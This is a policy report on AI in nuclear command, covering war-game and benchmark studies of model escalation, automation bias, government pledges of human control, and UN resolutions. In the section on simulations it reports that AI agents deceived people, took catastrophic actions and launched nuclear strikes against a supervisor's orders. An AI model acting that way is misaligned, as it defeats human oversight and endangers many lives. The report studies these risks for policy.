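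By contrast, models escalated only once in more than 700 valid decisions in an earlier experiment of Payne's, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025). They faced three geopolitical scenarios in English and could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a reader who knew only one would have a badly distorted idea of how language models behave.

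### Earlier games and a larger test

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let models run eight invented nations for 14 turns. They tested five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, in a neutral scenario and in scenarios that began with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, even in the neutral scenario. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers, though most of the models took some. These models are several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as the start of a series.

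In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. Payne adds that the models failed to reproduce meaningful differences between opponents' characters. This would be a serious weakness in an adviser, since a leader in a crisis needs to know what kind of opponent he faces.

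Two other studies tested how stable the models' answers are. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI ran the largest test. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether the text mentioned a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. They gave each of the resulting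 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, shuffling the order of the answer choices, and collected about 380,000 responses.

Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of ERNIE's answers to 23% of GLM's. Both models are Chinese, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its behaviour. In Payne's games, by contrast, at least two choices in five were nuclear signals, threats or strikes. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so a difference between model versions cannot explain why its results differed. The more likely explanation is that Payne's models had an opponent, a score and a history of earlier moves, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked one question at a time.

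The extra sentences had a modest effect. Those mentioning a strategic nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. The country the model was advising mattered more. In otherwise identical situations, the average share across models was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines. A quarter of the answers for China that the researchers examined closely mentioned its policy of no first use. But an American officer who used such a model to predict North Korea's next move might get a prediction based on a stereotype.

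The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

### How people respond to AI advice

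Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), measured automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its wing tips. They then received a recommendation, sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Participants who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more tended to judge better when to rely on it.

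Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. After receiving advice, the cadets changed their answers in 14% of trials and the civilians in 23%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. How often they switched did not differ significantly between human and AI advisers. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians, and suggest that military education may partly explain this.

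A simpler explanation may be that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to defer to anyone. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, hardly better than guessing. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools. The experiment therefore gives some grounds for optimism about trained officers, but it can't show that training in AI made the difference.

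Reliable software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Nuclear warning software would be right almost every day because there is almost never an attack. Its operators could come to trust it because of that record, which is very little evidence of how it would perform in a real crisis.

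The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice from a machine, can also kill people. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode the system.

### From simulations to real decisions

Payne's and Rivera's models acted without anyone's approval, so their results apply most directly to autonomous launch, as do those of Xu and colleagues (2025), who ran 14,400 simulations of AI agents. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), some agents took catastrophic actions and deceived people, and stronger reasoning often made this more likely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that models carried out nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These are good reasons not to give a language model control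 of nuclear weapons. Applying the games' results to decision support, where a person still decides, requires more assumptions.

One assumption is that governments would use models like those in the experiments. A defence ministry would probably add its own instructions, documents and software, and Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the underlying model and needs separate testing. It could be more or less cautious. Precise rates of escalation are therefore unlikely to carry over, and Payne leaves open whether newer versions will behave like the ones he tested. Inconsistency is more likely to carry over, since separate studies by Shrivastava and Jensen, two years apart, both found it.

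A war game may also represent a crisis poorly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tested models' military decisions, argues that war games depend on realism and that a more abstract game can change how much moral judgement enters into the choices. Jensen and colleagues gave models no option to consult allies, send a private message or ask for more information, all of which a real leader can do. When they reran a sample of prompts with "none of the above" as an extra choice, models took it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, though mostly to combine the existing options or attach conditions to them.

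Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues put the same questions to people. Human players might well have used nuclear weapons too under Payne's scoring system, because that was often how to win his game. Without a human comparison, these studies are better evidence of how models differ from one another, and of what changes their answers, than of whether models are more dangerous than people.

The effect of AI advice on leaders is the least studied link. None of these experiments placed an AI adviser beside a serving official in a nuclear crisis, and Jensen and colleagues list research on people working with models as still to be done. The aircraft task had a correct answer, which participants could check in the easier rounds, but a president who asks an AI whether to threaten a nuclear strike has no correct answer to check the advice against. However, a president also has more advisers than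 the participants did and usually has more than ten seconds to decide.

A model might have more influence earlier, when staff officers use one to draft the options. If it behaved like the models in Payne's games, it would leave out concessions, and the leader might never see a way to back down. If it behaved like those in the larger test, it would often include a nuclear threat, but two officers who asked the same question might find a threat in only one of their drafts. Running each question many times would expose this inconsistency, but someone would still have to add any option the model never offers.

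## What human control over nuclear weapons means

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will keep control over nuclear weapons or over decisions to use them, but they have not agreed on what this requires. Some statements cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the warnings and advice that lead up to it. All of them are short, and testing them on difficult examples is the easiest way to find out what they rule out.

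### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system detects something, selects a response and carries it out. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person selects and authorises the action, as when a missile crew has to turn its keys. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some warships' defensive guns can work this way against incoming missiles. A human is out of the loop if the system acts and nobody can intervene, as with a sea mine.

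According to the Arms Control Association, the US Department of Defense adopted its definition of "in the loop" in 2012, for weapons that engage specific targets. The definition suits a missile crew but is awkward for a warning centre, which engages no targets. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that even for weapons, the phrase wrongly suggests that a person guides the weapon from launch to impact. Human control over a nuclear missile ends at launch. Instead of a person "in the loop", the department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

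The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" each describe human control over one action, not over a whole command system. A country could keep a person in the loop for launching missiles, on the loop for defending its networks and out of the loop for filtering sensor data. Its government could truthfully say it had a human in the loop, even if software errors affected everything the leader saw.

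### What governments have promised

In November 2024, the United States and China made one of the narrowest promises about human control over nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the two presidents affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

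India's position is similar. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times. An earlier statement by Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri, from February 2026, has been quoted in two versions. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", which might include decisions to raise alert levels or move warheads. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) quotes him as speaking only of the decision to use the weapons, and Tewari's words match that version.

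France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for an NPT review conference. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of the same year promised a human "in the loop" for the same actions. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", without the words "all actions critical to". A government could argue that this newer wording requires only one person somewhere in the process, whereas the 2022 wording requires a person at every critical step.

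Congress used different wording again in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so failing to object would not count.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the broadest text, covering nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as a whole. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

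| Who and when | Key words | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| France, United Kingdom and United States, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Critical steps before and after the decision |
| US Congress, 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
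| UN General Assembly, 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | All NC3 systems |
| Russia, 2026 (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not specified |
| India, October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | The decision |
| Pakistan, in reply to a UN resolution of 2024 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision, to a standard that Pakistan does not define |

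Pakistan has also endorsed broader language. It supported the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, as did France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The blueprint repeats the 2022 phrase about informing and executing decisions.

Britain and China have also each made a statement of their own. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy promises that "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons will continue whatever AI its strategic systems use. A Chinese white paper from November 2025 calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. The call for human control matters more, because a government can hold a person responsible for something they had no power to prevent.

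The Arms Control Association lists no comparable statement from Israel or North Korea. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic retaliation appears to conflict with human control, although it does not specify whether a machine or an officer would start the strike.

### Five hard cases

Each of these cases involves a different link between AI and nuclear use:

- Software merges the sensor data and tells the leader that an attack has begun, and no officer checks its conclusion first.
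- Software drafts the strike options, and the leader has five minutes to choose.
- Software detects that an attack has destroyed the leadership and passes launch authority to a crew, which then decides.
- An AI agent disconnects parts of an NC3 network to stop an intruder, while an operator watches and can overrule it.
- A conventional weapon guided by AI selects and destroys an enemy radar that also watches for nuclear attack.

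The verdicts below are based on the literal wording of each statement. Governments might interpret their own statements differently, and the Arms Control Association notes that they have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for applying them. Saying that a statement "permits" something means only that its wording does not prohibit it.

| Wording | Unchecked AI warning | AI-drafted options | Launch authority passed on | Autonomous cyber defence | Strike on a dual-use radar |
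|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| France, United Kingdom and United States | Forbids | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Permits |
| US Congress | Permits | Permits | Leaves open | Permits | Permits |
| UN General Assembly | Leaves open | Leaves open | Forbids | Leaves open | Permits |
| Russia | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Permits |
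| India | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Pakistan | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Permits | Permits |

Only two of the 35 entries are prohibitions, and both are weaker than they look. The 2022 wording requires human involvement in producing a report of incoming missiles, because such a report is critical to informing a president. But an officer who glances at the software's conclusion and forwards it is arguably involved. The General Assembly's "oversight" is looser still, since it could mean supervising the software in general without checking each alarm.

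If AI drafts the options, the leader still makes the decision, which is all that the US-China and Indian wordings require. But options drafted by software during an attack would not get most of the review that goes into the president's black book. The 2022 wording suggests that someone on the staff should take part in the drafting but doesn't specify how much. Pakistan's wording includes "meaningful", which at least leaves room to question whether choosing from a machine's list in five minutes amounts to control.

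Russia's Perimeter is the real system closest to the case of passed-on authority. Most public knowledge of it comes from accounts that former Soviet officers gave after the Cold War. They said that it entered service in the mid-1980s and that the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If the system then lost contact with the high command and its sensors registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, it would give a small crew in a deep bunker the authority to launch. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty. Outsiders do not know how Russia has modernised it since, whether a crew still takes the last step, or whether any part of it uses machine learning.

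If a crew does take the last step, Perimeter fits the US-China and Indian wordings, because people decide whether to launch. But software would have determined that these officers, rather than the president, had the authority to decide. The General Assembly came closest to ruling this out when it urged nuclear-armed states to declare that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The clause from Congress requires human action in executing the president's decisions, but it does not cover a situation in which no president or successor is left to make one.

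Russia's statement promises "strict oversight" by the country's highest military and political leaders, who would presumably be dead by the time Perimeter acted. Moscow could answer that they exercised their oversight when they switched the system on, and it could say the same about a version with no crew. A wording that requires a human decision but doesn't specify when the person must make it could therefore allow even fully automatic retaliation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliatory launch highly risky and recommends avoiding it.

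A strict rule could do harm in autonomous cyber defence, because an intruder may spread in seconds, before anyone can approve a response. A useful system probably allows no more human control than a person on the loop. However, an agent that cut off a radar to contain malware could blind the warning centre during a crisis. The American "in the loop" policy would require a person to authorise that step if it counted as critical to informing the president. A workable rule might let the agent act alone where its actions can be quickly reversed, but require approval before it disconnects a sensor or a channel for launch orders.

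None of the seven wordings applies to a conventional strike on a dual-use radar, because all of them concern nuclear decisions or a state's own nuclear systems. Yet such a strike could put heavy pressure on the other side's nuclear decisions. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition, at targets including an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead. India could have caused that dilemma while fully keeping its promise about nuclear decisions. China's reference to "all relevant weapons systems" might cover an AI-guided conventional strike, depending on what "relevant" means. Rules on autonomous conventional weapons could cover it too, but Africanews' *Nations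 agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that UN talks in November 2026 produced only a pledge of further discussions.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine, and that the danger comes from AI's effects on people through arms races, miscalculation and machine speed. If so, the narrowest promises, which only keep the launch decision with humans, mainly rule out something nobody intends to do.

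Commitments to human control may still have some value in case a government changes its mind. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". Part of his reason was that his service had not yet fully studied the AI it was introducing for routine work. A later commander might consider the technology ready.

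### Whether a human decision-maker is enough

If a person must approve any nuclear launch, a machine's mistake cannot start a nuclear war by itself. But this approval protects against the mistake only if the person has time to think, information that does not all come through the same machine, the competence to judge that information, and the freedom to refuse.

The most obvious problem is how little time leaders may have. An American president might have seven minutes or fewer to decide, and Pakistan's leaders had less than one minute to identify the BrahMos. None of the official wordings sets a minimum time for a decision. AI could give leaders a few more minutes at most by checking the data faster.

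A better reply is that the time available depends mostly on nuclear posture. A government can take hours or days to decide if it is willing to wait until warheads land and could still retaliate with its surviving weapons. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and since 1998 it has sponsored UN resolutions against keeping arsenals on hair-trigger alert. With this reply, the argument holds for states that can wait, but it remains weak for a leader who believes he must launch his silo-based missiles within minutes or lose them.

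The person also needs a way to discover that the machine is wrong. John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that using AI to combine many sources into one picture "may create false confidence" in what leaders see, according to the Arms Control Association. Advisers cannot correct the picture if they all rely on it, and those who have read the same AI summary may in effect give the president a single opinion. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist cited by Su and colleagues, says that because AI in nuclear control systems is opaque, people could doubt its conclusions in an emergency, when they have no time to investigate.

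One defence of current practice is that leaders have never looked at raw sensor data. Officers have always filtered and summarised it, and they make mistakes too. Somebody in the chain needs to be able to consult a source that the software has not processed, as American officers did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Engineers can check whether this is possible by tracing how each reading reaches the warning centre, so independent information is probably the easiest of the four conditions to turn into a design rule.

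Human competence is in doubt partly because people may trust an AI system too much or too little. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that either error can distort decisions, even while the system works as intended. Su and colleagues worry that people will gradually come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgement, and would then sincerely report that they were in control.

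The usual answer to doubts about the person's competence is training, and the West Point cadets' resistance to bad advice gives it modest support. Another answer is that the machine is no better qualified, because there have been too few nuclear crises for either people or software to have learned much from experience. That is a good reason not to replace the person, but it doesn't show that the person is competent enough.

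Freedom to refuse depends partly on law and discipline, and partly on what happens if the person does nothing. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so an officer who freezes from confusion or fear has in effect agreed. With a human in the loop, the same officer's hesitation prevents the action. The phrase "positive human actions" is valuable because it makes inaction count as refusal.

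An officer's formal freedom to overrule warning software may mean little in practice. Suppose the software gives a 98% probability of attack and the officer overrules it. If he is wrong, his country may lose its land-based missiles, and everyone will know who ignored the warning. If he follows the software and it is wrong, he can at least say that he followed procedure. Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to treat a missile warning as a false alarm shows that an officer can refuse under such pressure, but we can't tell from one case how many would. Commanders could make refusal more likely by promising not to punish officers who report honest doubt, and by including false alarms in exercises so that officers become used to refusing.

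A default of inaction also partly compensates when the other three conditions are not met. A leader who lacks time, has only one source or does not understand the software can decline to launch. But he might also decline during a real attack, which weakens the "always" half of the "always/never" requirement.

### Rival standards

The word "control" is vague, so several people have proposed something more exact. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The term comes from the debate about autonomous conventional weapons, where a 2024 UN report summarised what many states think a person needs for such control. This includes enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to limit its tasks, targets, area and duration of use, to change its mission, and to interrupt or deactivate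 it.

Not all of this applies to nuclear weapons. Nobody can interrupt a ballistic missile or change its mission after launch, so everything on the list would have to apply earlier, to the systems that warn, advise and transmit orders. For a warning system, enough information might mean knowing which sensors support an alarm and how often the software has been wrong. The ability to deactivate might mean that a warning centre can keep working with the AI switched off. A definition this detailed would settle several of the entries that the present wordings leave open.

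Agreement on vocabulary will be slow. American and Chinese experts have met since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue organised by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, they found that they needed a glossary from each side to understand each other. Separate glossaries reduce misunderstanding, but a shared definition would also require one side to give up its own.

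In its reply to a UN resolution on military AI, Russia called human control over weapons "an important constraint" but opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define it. It objected for the same reason to "forms and degree of human involvement" and to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability".

Russia is correct that the law contains no settled definition of human control, but that is a reason to write one. Russia's own promise that human judgement will play a "decisive role" is no clearer. Su and colleagues mention a suspicion that Russia's real motive is to keep the option of a military advantage. The United States and Britain also want discretion. The United States prefers "judgment" to "control" for conventional weapons, and Britain argues that the right amount of human involvement depends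 on the weapon and the circumstances.

Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the principle for a different reason. According to Su and colleagues, their officials have said in private meetings that a rule about human control might seem to legitimise nuclear use as long as a human orders it. The United States left the principle out of a declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support for the text in 2023. The General Assembly addressed the same worry by making its demand apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

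Saltini and Pan propose to regulate the result and let each state choose how to achieve it. Their model is the safety of nuclear power stations. The American nuclear regulator explains such rules with the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by rip-cord or by an automatic device. In 1975 the American Reactor Safety Study began to estimate how likely a series of failures was to end in an accident, and by 1986 the regulator had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. For nuclear weapons, Saltini and Pan suggest that states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million per year.

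An event tree is the tool for estimating that risk. It begins with one thing going wrong and multiplies the probabilities that each successive safeguard fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI warning system reports a non-existent attack once in ten years. Other software misses the error one time in 100, the officers miss it one time in 100, and the leader then launches one time in ten. The risk per year is

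0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million, which is ten times the proposed limit. Now suppose that the officers can see only the AI's output and miss the error half the time. The risk rises to one in 20,000, or 500 times the limit, although the same people are still in the loop. The calculation has the merit of treating the human as a safeguard with a failure rate, which can get worse when engineers change the system around him.

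The method is weak because nobody knows the real probabilities. No nuclear weapon has been launched by accident in about eighty years, but a record of that length can only show, with 95% confidence, that the risk has been below about 4% a year. Demonstrating a risk of one in ten million a year from experience alone would take about 30 million years without an accident. States would have to rely on models, and Shanahan argues in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation can capture the whole of NC3 in a real crisis. Multiplying the probabilities that each safeguard fails is also valid only if each probability takes the earlier failures into account, and a crisis could make several safeguards fail together. Saltini and Pan concede that such methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, which is a serious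 limitation when the main safeguard is a human.

They reply that the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would reveal how little a promise of human control guarantees. A stronger defence is that engineers can often tell which of two designs is safer without knowing the exact risk of either. An event tree, for example, would show that taking away the officers' separate view of the sensors is dangerous under almost any plausible numbers. The method therefore looks useful now for comparing designs within one country. But if rivals used it to set a limit in an agreement, each would have to trust the other's secret estimates. Saltini and Pan's complaint that nobody can easily verify a promise of human control applies just as much to a promised probability.

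A third approach is to agree on particular safeguards. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature in the Arms Control Association's journal, argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Based on the four conditions for a useful human decision, states could, for example, keep each sensor's readings available without AI processing, require a person to confirm every attack assessment against those readings, and ensure that no launch order goes out unless someone acts to send it. Officers in a warning centre would know whether their own equipment complied with such rules, which they could not know about a limit of one in ten million. However, the rules would not produce a figure for the remaining risk.

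## What the United Nations and treaty conferences can do

A nuclear-armed state can ignore most of what international forums decide about its command system. Some forums can adopt a text by majority vote over the objections of nuclear-armed states, but only as a recommendation. Decisions in other forums would carry more weight, but a single government can block them.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states taking part | How it decides | Most it can produce |
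|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All nine | Majority vote, no veto | Recommendations, or the text of a treaty that states may then join |
| NPT review conference | The P5 | Consensus | A final document in which the parties agree how to carry out the treaty |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | All except North Korea | Consensus | A protocol that binds the states that accept it |
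| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the ban treaty) | None | By agreement among its parties | Obligations for its parties |
| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | Those that choose to attend | Each government decides whether to endorse the text | A voluntary declaration |

None of the five forums can bind a nuclear-armed state by majority vote alone, and the Security Council's five permanent members each have a veto. Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Council in September 2025 against leaving humanity's fate to an algorithm (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

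A majority in the General Assembly can still adopt a treaty that one state has blocked elsewhere. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva negotiating body that works by consensus. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. But a vote cannot make states join a treaty, and this one is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first. The United States, China and India are among those that have not.

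### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Mexico proposed Resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The UN General Assembly lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. None of them has nuclear weapons, though the Soviet Union tested weapons in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested theirs in what is now Kiribati.

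The resolution has nine preambular paragraphs, which give reasons, and four operative ones, which make requests. In the first three preambular paragraphs, the UN General Assembly reaffirms that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons would guarantee that nobody uses them, recalls its 1978 appeal for proposals to prevent nuclear war, and acknowledges an urgent need to reduce the risk in the meantime. It adds that reducing the risk is no substitute for disarmament. In the fourth, it notes that states are bringing AI into weapons and the systems that support them.

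In the fifth and sixth paragraphs, the Assembly worries that decision-making driven by AI could reduce human control, distort the setting in which leaders decide and leave them less time, especially when they are deciding whether to launch. It also lists technical faults, including malfunction, intrusion, bias and hallucinations, that could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use.

States voted separately on the paragraph about technical faults. In the plenary, 104 supported it, 7 opposed it and 47 abstained. Switzerland abstained on it in committee but voted for the resolution as a whole. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate argued that the paragraph mixed general digital risks with AI-specific ones, and that it might exaggerate by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Both points have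 some merit. The American false alarm of June 1980 was caused by a faulty chip and involved no AI, and an AI error would lead to a launch only if several people and other systems failed to stop it.

In the seventh and eighth paragraphs, the Assembly takes note of the 2024 promise by the United States and China and of the policy of France and Britain, and urges other states to make similar declarations. In the ninth, it says that AI could help verify disarmament, and that AI applications related to nuclear weapons should also help reduce risk.

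The first operative paragraph demands human control and oversight over NC3 systems. "Demands" is about as strong a verb as the Assembly can use, but the paragraph is still not binding.

The second urges "nuclear-weapon States" that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm human control and put it into practice. It also asks them to tell "relevant forums" how they are doing this, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". A government could therefore comply by publishing one sentence and keeping the rest secret. The NPT uses "nuclear-weapon States" only for the P5, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could claim that the request does not apply to them, although the demand for human control is not limited to "nuclear-weapon States".

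The third operative paragraph stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that make a state's conduct easier for others to understand), and leaves existing forums to develop them. The fourth puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next annual session. Even this agenda item was controversial, with 104 states voting for it in the plenary, 8 voting against and 44 abstaining, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

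The resolution does not set up a working group, schedule a meeting or ask the Secretary-General for a report. Switzerland complained that the text has too little detail on how the follow-up should work and on what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee, in which all UN members debate disarmament and security, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it both times, and the Central African Republic joined them in the second vote.

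*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that all nuclear weapons states either abstained or opposed the nuclear text. That means China abstained, as did India and Pakistan if RSIS is counting states outside the NPT. On the same day, the Assembly voted on resolution 80/58, which concerns military AI in general. Comparing the two votes shows which governments objected only to the nuclear text.

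| State | AI in NC3 (80/23) | Military AI in general (80/58) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Against |
| France | Against | In favour or absent |
| United Kingdom | Against | In favour or absent |
| China | Abstained | In favour or absent |
| India | Abstained | In favour or absent |
| Pakistan | Abstained | In favour or absent |

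France delivered a joint statement explaining its vote and those of the United Kingdom and the United States. The three are very unlikely to have objected to the whole principle, since the Assembly was quoting words they had all used in 2022. They more likely objected to the scope. Their own promise covers actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use, whereas the Assembly's demand covers NC3 systems as a whole, which would include routine software for maintenance or message traffic. The opening paragraph on eliminating nuclear weapons is a less likely reason, because the P5 accepted nearly the same sentence at the NPT review conferences of 2000 and 2010.

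The United States also had more general complaints about that year's nuclear resolutions. Its delegate said that the failure of China and Russia to engage in arms control was holding back disarmament, not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". The delegate also asked the sponsors of annual resolutions to bring them back only every two or three years, so a new yearly agenda item went against what Washington wanted.

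Russia had already told the UN that it opposed terms about human control that international law does not define, and resolution 80/23 defines neither "control" nor "oversight". That objection is the most plausible reason for Russia's vote, though probably not the only one.

China, India and Pakistan also explained their positions. China abstained even though the Assembly had praised its joint promise with the United States. That promise, like India's position, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that wants to promise no more than that would have trouble accepting a demand that covers the whole command system. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, lists no explanation from Israel or North Korea.

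Some allies of nuclear-armed states were uneasy too. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, praised Mexico's efforts but abstained, citing the need to balance the risks of AI against its opportunities. Egypt voted in favour, but its delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition during the negotiations and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Switzerland said the same revisions had broadened support. Both were probably right, since the revisions helped win over cautious states without nuclear weapons but no nuclear-weapon states.

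### Resolution 80/58 and the Geneva exchange

The Netherlands and South Korea proposed resolution 80/58 on military AI, which the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution is less specific than the nuclear one but had a more practical result, a three-day meeting in Geneva.

The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that the American delegation said it changed its vote because the resolution risked leading to a global regime of "centralised control over a critical technology" and over American troops. The delegation added that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would be a gross violation of national sovereignty. A three-day discussion is far from such a regime, but Washington objected to what it thought the discussion would lead to. Klare links the change to President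 Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI, and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls would hold back their work.

The meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), it was the first of its kind under UN auspices, and both states and non-governmental organisations took part. It was an "informal exchange", so governments could compare positions but not negotiate a text. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs organised it and was to summarise the discussion for the Assembly that autumn.

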